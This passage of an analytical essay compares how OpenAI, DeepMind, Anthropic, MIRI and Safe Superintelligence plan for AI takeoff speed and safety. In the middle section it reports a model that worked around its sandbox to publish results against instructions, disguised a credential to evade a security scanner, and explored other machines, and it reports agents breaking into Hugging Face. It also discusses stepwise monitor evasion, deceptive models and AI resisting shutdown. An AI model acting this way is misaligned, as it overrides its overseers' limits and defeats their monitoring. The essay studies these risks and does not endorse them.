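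The history matters because it affects how much evidence of danger a lab will demand before it delays a release. Brundage worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company should "just keep shipping". Mowshowitz adds that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only because nothing much happened. The staged release let OpenAI learn this while it could still change course.

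### Continuous progress can be very fast

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view rather than the institute's, mainly criticizes OpenAI's statement for being unclear about pace. OpenAI calls progress continuous, which forecasters usually take to mean that new results fall on the trend line through earlier ones. But OpenAI also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s. The MIRI author finds this prediction reasonable but doubts that it comes from extending existing trends, because it seems to require something new, such as recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI instead uses "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", the prediction contradicts its claim that progress is continuous.

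The author also objects that being able to predict a change doesn't make it manageable. OpenAI's method needs successive models to be closely similar and to have enough time between them, but the statement contains almost nothing about the time.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a lab releases models very often and changes little between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar.

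The MIRI author's other main objection is to the plan this learning is meant to support. OpenAI hopes to use increasingly intelligent AI to align superintelligence, and admits that nobody has proved this will work. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to solve the alignment problem, how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe, or how far apart those two levels are. If the dangerous level comes first, a lab that advances in small steps will still reach it before AI can solve the alignment problem.

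A defender of OpenAI could answer that no single system has to solve alignment. Many weaker systems might each contribute a little, and small steps give a lab more chances to notice trouble and stop. This is a decent answer, but it requires tests that detect when systems are approaching a dangerous level, and a lab willing to act on the results. The MIRI author thinks that a company building something it can't yet control should have to show that it is safe, and should stop racing in the meantime.

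### DeepMind's version

Shah and colleagues state their assumptions more precisely, and they start out less trusting of trial and error. For most risks they recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and tightens safeguards where it occurs. They reject this approach for severe harms, meaning those that would significantly harm humanity, because developers can't wait for such a harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

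But a lab that prepares early has to work from limited evidence and may spend years on a problem that never arises. Shah and colleagues use their assumptions about how AI will develop to decide which problems to work on now.

Because they assume AI won't stop at human ability, they favour AI-assisted oversight. They think this could work when a system is moderately better than its overseers, but they don't claim it would work for superintelligence. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, they want an "anytime" approach, which favours rough methods that developers can add at short notice. Slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, might give stronger guarantees, and they think somebody should fund that too.

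The anytime approach also assumes that AI will keep developing through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. If progress on that path stalls, much of DeepMind's safety work will become less relevant, but most of the danger will also go away. If a different kind of AI becomes dominant, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

Their case for possible acceleration uses a simple growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and c a fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the amount of research effort is proportional to A, and the model gives

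dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The key quantity is their ratio, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Without new chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate is above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overstate growth, and new chips, which makes it understate growth. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway acceleration is plausible.

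DeepMind's plan depends on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capability won't leap ahead unless its inputs do. This assumption allows progress at any speed in calendar time. If a million AI researchers produced ten years of advances in one year, it would still hold, because the research effort would have grown as well. OpenAI, by contrast, makes a claim about calendar time when it describes usefulness growing "steadily over the years".

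Because of this assumption, Shah and colleagues prepare only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few rounds of growth in inputs. They can tolerate surprises that are rare, confined to narrow skills, and too small to take a model from useless to reliable in one step. Deployment plays a smaller role here than in OpenAI's plan. It helps DeepMind learn what its models can already do, since millions of users will probably discover an ability that the lab missed. The lab can then project the right trends forward.

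As evidence, Shah and colleagues point out that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. They found only a few cases in which a language model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy on a task in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly ten times as much training compute. They concede that researchers can often make a sudden gain look smooth by choosing a different measure, but tend to find that measure only afterwards, and that the measure that shows the jump may be the one that matters in practice.

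In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz praises DeepMind for stating its assumptions but calls the assumption of continuous progress "scary as all hell". A model's capability can improve smoothly while its behaviour changes abruptly, because a strategy such as deceiving an overseer may be useless until the model is good enough to succeed at it. Mowshowitz accepts that DeepMind should plan mainly for continuous progress, but thinks it also needs a plan for a sudden jump, including who may raise the alarm and what happens next.

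### What DeepMind leaves for later

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems. Changing any one of these would not have prevented the harm. They think addressing such risks usually requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply. Their scope therefore excludes much of what worries the gradual-diffusion camp, such as AI weakening democratic institutions through the ordinary pursuit of profit.

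They also leave for later the novel risks of superintelligence, the main worry of people who expect an abrupt takeoff. They argue that these risks should become foreseeable before they become real, provided that safety research accelerates along with capabilities. By then AI may be doing most of the research, with each aligned system helping to align its successor.

Only alignment training supports that chain of models aligning their successors. AI control might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't make the model do its best to align the next one, and sabotage in novel research is hard to spot. DeepMind funds both as layers of defence, but in a fast takeoff its plan would rely much more on alignment training.

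### When the doublings get shorter

Labs commonly decide in advance when to test their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of labs' policies by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the topics those policies cover. A schedule based on inputs works very differently as progress speeds up.

Suppose a lab tests its newest model each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in software, so better algorithms can double it without new chips. The tests take two weeks. The lab then watches people use the model for four weeks before the remaining failures show up, and needs four more weeks to build and check a fix, so the whole cycle takes ten weeks.

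In this invented example, effective compute at first doubles about every six months (24 weeks). Then AI takes over the research, as OpenAI later came to expect, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. The example assumes strong feedback. If r were as low as the chess estimate, each doubling on a fixed stock of chips would take longer than the last.

| Time until the next doubling | What the lab has finished by then | Effective compute of the newest model when the fix is ready, relative to the tested model |
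|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | Everything, with 14 weeks to spare | The same |
| 12 weeks | Everything, with 2 weeks to spare | The same |
| 6 weeks | The tests and the observation, but not the fix | 2 times |
| 3 weeks | The tests and one week of observation | 8 times |

The last column assumes that the pace in each row holds while the lab works. Every row is consistent with approximate continuity, because each model has twice the effective compute of the last and its capabilities might fall on trend. But in the bottom row, the model is three generations old by the time the lab finishes fixing it.

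Shah and colleagues would use AI to speed up the safety work as well. They expect this to happen to some extent anyway, because safety and capabilities research share many tasks, such as running experiments and building datasets. If AI makes testing and fixing eight times faster, matching the change in the doubling time, those six weeks of work shrink to about five days. Watching people use the model still takes four weeks, so the whole cycle takes nearly five weeks, but the next model arrives after three.

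So learning from deployment is the first part of the cycle to fail. A lab could recruit more users, which would expose rare failures sooner, or have AI systems simulate users. Neither would help much with harms that take weeks to develop, such as a slow-moving fraud or a person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

The lab could also wait for the fix before building the next model. Waiting doesn't set the lab back if effective compute doubles every 12 or 24 weeks, but if it doubles every three, a rival that doesn't wait would have eight times the lab's effective compute by the time the fix was ready. At that pace, learning from deployment works only if the lab can slow down without falling too far behind, or can get its rivals to slow down too.

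### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real case of learning from use. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

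Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it worked in, and published the results. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checked actions one at a time could miss the plan.

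OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, however, the model had explored other machines without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

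OpenAI concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and it largely did. No one had thought to test for these failures, but real use exposed them while few people had access. Fixing them also made the model safer in practice. A lab that relied only on its existing tests would have released the model more widely with the same faults.

But the deployment that worked was small, internal and closely watched, more like the staged release of GPT-2 than the launch of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence for releasing models to the public in order to learn from them. OpenAI was also lucky that the model wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI would have learned less from a model that hid its intentions, and perhaps nothing until it was too late. Even the harmless leak could not be undone. OpenAI quickly took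 the public post down, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

The case also supports Mowshowitz's point about abrupt behaviour. Persistence may well have increased gradually from model to model, but the result changed from a model giving up to a model breaking out. A test that ended after half an hour would have missed the escape.

Within a month, OpenAI had to deal with failures before deployment. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving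 resources to safety.

If a model can cause serious harm while the lab is still testing it, a cautious release comes too late to be the main protection. OpenAI's later plan, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November), reflects this. It starts with containing models during research, then covers testing and monitoring them in internal use, and only then turns to protecting the public.

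## The self-improvement view and the bets of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 plan assumed that people would build each new model, using what they had learned from the last one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they expected AI to take over a growing share of this work, and perhaps eventually all of it. If they are right, today's model also helps build its successor, so a fault in its aims might carry over, and the lab has less time to find it.

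### Anthropic's 2023 portfolio

The strategy in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests on three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

In the optimistic scenario, existing alignment techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and its own Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. The remaining dangers would come mostly from misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected its alignment research to matter less in this case and thought it might switch some effort to helping policymakers.

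In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic aimed the portfolio mainly at this scenario because extra research makes the most difference there. If the problem turned out to be fairly easy, the company would keep refining methods like Constitutional AI. If it was harder, the best bet would be mechanistic interpretability, reverse-engineering a model's computation into steps that people can follow.

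In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or choose its values. Anthropic's job would then be to show this convincingly and warn the world's institutions so they could prevent anyone from building such a system. Even failed research would be useful, since repeated failure by people trying hard is evidence for halting development.

Anthropic divided its alignment work accordingly. One part develops training methods and the other looks for flaws in them, and the harder alignment is, the more the company would rely on the second. If the training methods go well, models will pass even very hard tests, but a model might pass because it has good aims or because it is pretending to. The best and worst scenarios could therefore look the same until AI is very powerful. Anthropic thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without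 interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

Anthropic chose projects to cover different possibilities for how hard alignment is, but hardly at all for how fast AI arrives. It thought rapid progress was more likely than not and admitted that its whole view might be wrong, but it planned no separate projects in case AI took fifty years. It expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, compared with about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It already thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". Anthropic would have preferred the transition to take centuries, but said it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated.

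This one-sidedness is a bigger weakness than it looks, because Anthropic's portfolio covers a wide range of difficulties only if evidence about the difficulty arrives before dangerous models do. Anthropic planned to move its resources as it learned which scenario it was in, but in a fast takeoff much stronger models might arrive before it had finished studying the current ones. It also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

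### Three futures for AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, considers takeoff speed and describes three possible futures.

In one, progress stalls while today's AI spreads. More computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, or good research judgement might require an idea that nobody has had. The obstacle could also be physical, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Favaro and Clark include this future for completeness but consider it unlikely, because every capability Anthropic can measure has so far kept following the same curve. Even if AI never improved again, they would still expect large changes in the world. Societies would have more time to adapt than in either of the other futures.

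In another scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. The gains compound, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this is probably where the world is heading. A government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population, and anyone could use it to run propaganda tailored to each reader.

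The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which people would mostly oversee and check what is effectively a laboratory run by AI. Favaro and Clark call this plausible and say they are least certain about what would happen to alignment. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't find any. But the occasional misalignment in today's models might also grow with each generation until people lost control, and people might be unable to tell which was happening.

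The stalled future differs from the gradual-diffusion view, which doesn't require progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions would adopt AI slowly however fast it improved. Anthropic concedes part of their argument even for full self-improvement. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, so these bottlenecks would limit the pace of change for most people even if research inside the lab moved as fast as its computers allowed.

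### What Amdahl's law implies

Anthropic's name for this limit is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If people still have to do 5% of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most 20 times faster, even if AI does the other 95% instantly.

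Anthropic doesn't apply the law to a future in which models stop improving, but the law holds there too. In that future, s stops growing, so most further gains have to come from raising p, which means reorganizing work so that AI can do more of it, as factory owners reorganized their factories to use electricity.

In the human-directed future, the work that people still do limits the speedup. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would cap the speedup at between 11 and 100 times. The forecast that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 requires a 100-fold speedup, the very top of that range. For them to do the work of 100,000, the human share would have to fall to 0.1%. People might achieve this by giving much broader instructions, but then AI would be making many of the choices that supposedly distinguish this future from full self-improvement.

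The law also applies to Anthropic's answer to critics who say that choosing what to work on is the most important part of research and that AI is still worse at it than people. Favaro and Clark reply that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with great ideas arriving years apart. They think progress would keep accelerating even if AI never acquired good judgement. Their reply holds for speed but overstates the acceleration. If the human share of the work stays fixed, research speeds up until it reaches the cap and then continues at a constant, much faster pace. It keeps accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking. A lab could still be in serious trouble without a runaway process, because an 11-fold speedup would fit a year's research into about five weeks.

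The most worrying implication for safety is that human checking becomes the slow step. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of its code, and it now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes too. The more a lab automates everything else, the more it gains by cutting back on human checking. In the human-directed future, much of the safety investment should therefore go into tools that let a few people verify a lot of work.

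Under full self-improvement, no human step remains to slow research inside the lab, so the limit described by Amdahl's law no longer provides a safeguard there. Computing power would set the pace. The remaining bottlenecks would all be outside the lab, where they would slow AI's benefits but do little to stop a lab from training a dangerous model.

### Clark's forecast and the fire drill

A month earlier, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a chance of at least 60% that a frontier model could train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. He based this mainly on public evidence that AI could already do most of the engineering in AI development. He expected a wait because AI had not yet shown much ability to produce unconventional ideas. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark said, current methods probably have some fundamental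 deficiency that people will have to fix.

Part of Clark's evidence is that the industry is trying to automate AI research. Labs have made this an explicit goal, investors have put enormous sums behind them, and a startup called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to do it. This is reasonable evidence, but it means the 60% is partly a forecast of what Anthropic and its rivals will choose to do. The forecast could also fail because the labs slow down.

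Clark illustrated the danger with a calculation. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and each generation of AI inherits the errors of the last, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects any errors. If checks between generations caught nine out of ten new errors, accuracy would still be about 95% after 500 generations. But the checks would have to keep working as the models further surpassed the people and systems checking them.

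Three days after Clark's forecast, Anthropic (2026) published the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads and which studies AI's effects on the world from inside the company. It has four areas: how AI spreads through the economy, threats and resilience, how people and AI systems affect each other in practice, and AI-driven research. The questions on AI-driven research are the ones a lab would ask if it expected a fast takeoff:

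- How can anyone measure the overall speed of AI research, and which measurements would give early warning of self-improvement?
- If an intelligence explosion began, at what points could people slow it down, and should governments or companies have the power to do so?
- What would a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion look like, if it were to test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments?

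Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded that labs don't plan fire drills for problems they think are decades away. It also called the agenda "a positioning play", since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible lab, but the two explanations are compatible.

The rest of the agenda suits a slower takeoff. Anthropic wants to find out which parts of society most need investment in resilience, and whether automated patching could keep up with automated attacks when regulators and insurers take years to respond. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads in each sector, roughly as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly because of how institutions work, while Anthropic is asking whether someone might have to slow it deliberately.

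An agenda made up of questions is a fairly small bet, because a lab can publish one without changing what it builds. Anthropic quickly followed its agenda with *When AI builds itself*, which disclosed internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. In the paper, Anthropic also offered to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same. The company says the institute's findings will increasingly inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company focused on the long-term benefit of humanity. The agenda could therefore affect more than what Anthropic publishes, if the trust acts on those findings.

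### Pachocki's case for building it and slowing down

OpenAI began moving toward the self-improvement view in autumn 2025, when it announced plans for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. OpenAI met the first target by its own measurements. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aimed to have the full researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

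Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the reasoning behind the plan the same day in *An Alien Mind*. Based on internal results that outsiders can't check, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue until AI improved itself. He thought AI gets more intelligent mainly because labs use more computing power, and that automated research is a more dramatic way of turning computing power into intelligence. He also thought nobody was prepared for the consequences.

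Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, so even the developers don't fully understand the result and are sometimes surprised by it. He therefore cares most about whether a model's values carry over to situations that its training didn't cover. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but can fail outside the training cases. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, refrained from manipulating people but broke other rules. A lab can instead start from a model that has learned good habits from text, but training it hard on difficult goals may then teach it to bend its principles to reach them.

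His proposed solution is an automated AI researcher that works with people on alignment. He argues that major advances in safety have usually come from general progress in AI. Human feedback became a practical way to train assistants as language models improved, and reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. If that pattern holds, a lab needs to direct its automated research towards more such advances, and must build an evidence-based argument for safety before each increase in capability. Altman and Pachocki (2026) had made a similar point in June in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that OpenAI would need AI to work alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment.

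OpenAI's expectation of self-improvement had already affected how it used its resources. Pachocki says the company could have improved its models at mathematical research by focusing on it, but chose not to because self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. This is one of the clearest cases of a lab citing a takeoff scenario to explain why it chose one investment over another, though the investment it chose was partly in capabilities.

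Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Aligned AI could secure important systems before such agents act, stop them when they do, and invent new protections. This would build societal resilience on a much shorter schedule than Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They would use the time before an attack to strengthen institutions, whereas Pachocki sees a "narrow window" for using the best models to secure critical systems.

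Pachocki largely accepts one limit to this argument. A defensive AI with access to power grids and hospitals would itself be dangerous if it were misaligned, so the need for defence justifies training only as fast as alignment allows. He warns against using that need as an excuse for recklessness. The argument is also weaker for automating AI research in particular, because a lab can build better tools for finding and patching flaws without building a system that designs its own successor.

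Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before continuing. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce these standards.

OpenAI then took some steps in this direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized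 behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, OpenAI argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

Slowing one model doesn't necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% the following week. But other models' share of the chips rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, since the work moved away from the model that looked most dangerous. But a slowdown meant to buy time for alignment research would need to limit total computing power, or at least control how the freed chips are used.

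### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept

The 2025 statement represented the company's position, whereas *An Alien Mind* is one executive's essay. But OpenAI published the essay on its own site and acted consistently with it in the following weeks.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Pachocki, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected progress | A series of systems whose usefulness grows steadily | Further jumps at least as large as recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development |
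| How to learn about safety | Mainly by testing current models and watching people use them | Mainly by testing whether alignment carries over to new situations, with AI helping to do the research |
| Purpose of releasing models | To learn, let society adapt and spread the benefits | Defence becomes a primary focus, alongside the benefits |
| AI's role in alignment | Promising but unproven | Part of the company's most urgent goal |
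| When to slow down | When a model's own risks are unacceptable | Whenever confidence in safety falls behind, preferably across the industry |
| Outside rules | Voluntary commitments and common-sense regulation | Mandatory safety standards and international coordination |

The biggest change is in calendar time. Pachocki no longer assumes there will be enough time to study each generation in use before the next one arrives. OpenAI has not gone back to expecting a discontinuous leap. Pachocki writes of "jumps", but he explains them by growth in computing power, so they are compatible with approximate continuity.

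OpenAI still prefers experiment to theory. In 2025, it doubted that anyone could predict every alignment problem from theoretical principles, and Pachocki says there is still no satisfactory theory of how models generalize. Both documents call for people to stay in control and rely on AI to help align its successors. Much more of the company's plan now depends on AI being able to do this, which is unproven.

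The change happened in stages. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it got closer to self-improving systems. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown. They said this before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't be what convinced OpenAI that self-improvement was coming. But it may well explain why Pachocki later wanted slowdowns to start becoming normal without waiting for such an organization to exist.

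### Forecasting what they are building

The main objection to Anthropic and OpenAI is that they are working to bring about the recursive self-improvement they warn of. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* says that its Recursive Self-Improvement team builds systems to speed up the company's research and ultimately conduct it, and trains models to develop the capabilities they still lack. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI published figures showing how much AI was accelerating its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on the essay *An Alien Mind* that shares its title, concludes from the essay that labs can steer progress in capabilities and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement.

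Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts the objection more harshly. It says that if a lab argues both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. It also calls Pachocki's remedy circular, because he would use an AI that nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding AI. Some people inside the labs share the underlying fear. Parekh (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry because he thought labs were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control.

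The labs reply in part that AI was heading toward self-improvement anyway. Pachocki calls it a natural conclusion of sustained progress, and Anthropic says it may be a "natural dividend" of making models more capable. This is partly right, since a model that is good at programming will be useful for AI research whether or not its developer intended it. But self-improvement wouldn't need a dedicated team if it were only a by-product of progress, and OpenAI passed over mathematics to pursue it, so the labs are at least choosing how soon it arrives.

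Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that holding back alone would achieve little. Anthropic says that a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab leads. In 2023 it also justified staying at the frontier by saying that some dangers appear only in the most capable models and that some safety methods work only on them. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he believds there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Every leading lab can say this, so each one's progress gives the others a reason to continue. Pachocki more or less accepts this. He says his reasoning doesn't imply that the research community should collectively aim to greatly accelerate AI research, which is why he wants coordination. But coordination also has to appeal to those who are behind. The Huxiu commentary argues that slowing down would mean never catching up, and that international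 standards would turn the leaders' position into law.

The labs' best reply is that alignment may be too hard to solve without AI's help. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace with everything else. Huxiu's charge of circularity is too strong, because people often use tools they don't fully understand, and they can check some of an AI's research without understanding the AI. But this checking is difficult. Pachocki writes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safety is harder to measure than skills such as mathematics. An automated researcher trained by these methods would probably speed up capabilities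 more than alignment unless its developers deliberately corrected for this.

A lab can do this to some extent by deciding what its computers work on. When OpenAI moved restricted work into more secure environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment. But its September figures divide its AI agents' work into categories such as planning, coding and running experiments, without separating safety from capabilities, so outsiders can't tell which of the two the company is speeding up more.

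## The abrupt-takeoff view and its bet on being able to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI hope that AI will help solve alignment while it speeds up the rest of AI research. People who expect an abrupt takeoff doubt that there will be time for this. They think AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody learns much on the way, even if capability never makes a discontinuous jump. They value the ability to stop more than any other safety investment.

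### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. It first argues that nothing limits AI to human ability. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be.

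MIRI then argues that AI will move quickly from human level to superintelligence, because AI that can do AI research gets better at doing it. It concedes that physical tests would slow things down, much as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it expects a very fast thinker to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully, run simulations and get by with few expensive tests. Go is a poor guide here, since a program can play itself millions of times for almost nothing. AI research is somewhere between Go and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, but the largest are slow and costly, so the speed of the transition depends a good deal on how much can be learned from small ones.

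The next claim is that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals. Long, difficult tasks require a system that keeps pursuing its target despite obstacles, as a chess program does. That is fine if the target is right, but current training rewards behaviour and can't install a particular aim or confirm that it is there. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing and produced a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence with similarly skewed aims would treat attempts to retrain it or shut it down as obstacles, even if it had no malice.

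Labs usually fix such faults by trial and error. MIRI thinks labs won't get a second try with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems don't solve this, since a system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that could. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game while they know you're watching.

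This last step is too absolute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a real opportunity to break the rules and took it, and nobody was hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. So at least some dangerous tendencies appear in systems too weak to take over. But a model that behaves well until it can take over would leave no such evidence, and a lab still needs time to use the evidence it gets.

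MIRI's low opinion of most current technical research follows from these claims. Interpretability research might reveal that a system is dangerous, but it wouldn't make the system safe or stop other developers from building one. Completely isolating a superintelligence would make it harmless, but also useless. Using AI to solve alignment requires an AI that people can already trust. Even a well-funded crash programme would struggle, because too few people could recognise a correct solution. MIRI thinks the work may take several generations of researchers, in which case today's research matters little unless something gives them that much time.

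It therefore calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it safely. Its most immediate priority is an "off switch", meaning systems that would let governments shut down frontier projects or impose a ban. Governments would have to identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who gives the order to stop.

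A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Problem* argues that three years of working with near-human AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would lower MIRI's 90% to 30%, which is still high enough to want an off switch. But it would also make research done during those three years far more valuable than MIRI allows. The commenter sees a choice between improving the odds during such a period and working for a pause, and doubts that anyone can model the period well enough to be confident.

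### A lab that meant to skip the middle

Safe Superintelligence set out to do almost the reverse of what MIRI recommends. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, left to start the company, which planned a "straight shot" to a safe superintelligence as its first and only product. It meant to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without product deadlines or short-term commercial pressure. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion and told the public very little about its methods.

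The plan makes most sense if a lab learns little from selling weaker models that it couldn't learn in private, and if competition for customers makes labs careless. Both may be partly true. But a lab that skips the intermediate products loses whatever it would have learned from them, and if MIRI is right that there is no second try, the plan depends entirely on the first.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. People find very powerful AI hard to imagine, he said, so they need to see it. He still saw value in keeping out of the market race, but thought that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve a gradual release. This brings him only part of the way to OpenAI's iterative deployment. Gradually releasing a finished superintelligence gives society time to adjust, but the lab has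 already set the system's aims by then. Releasing weaker predecessors gives the lab a chance to find out that its methods don't work before it relies on them for a superintelligence.

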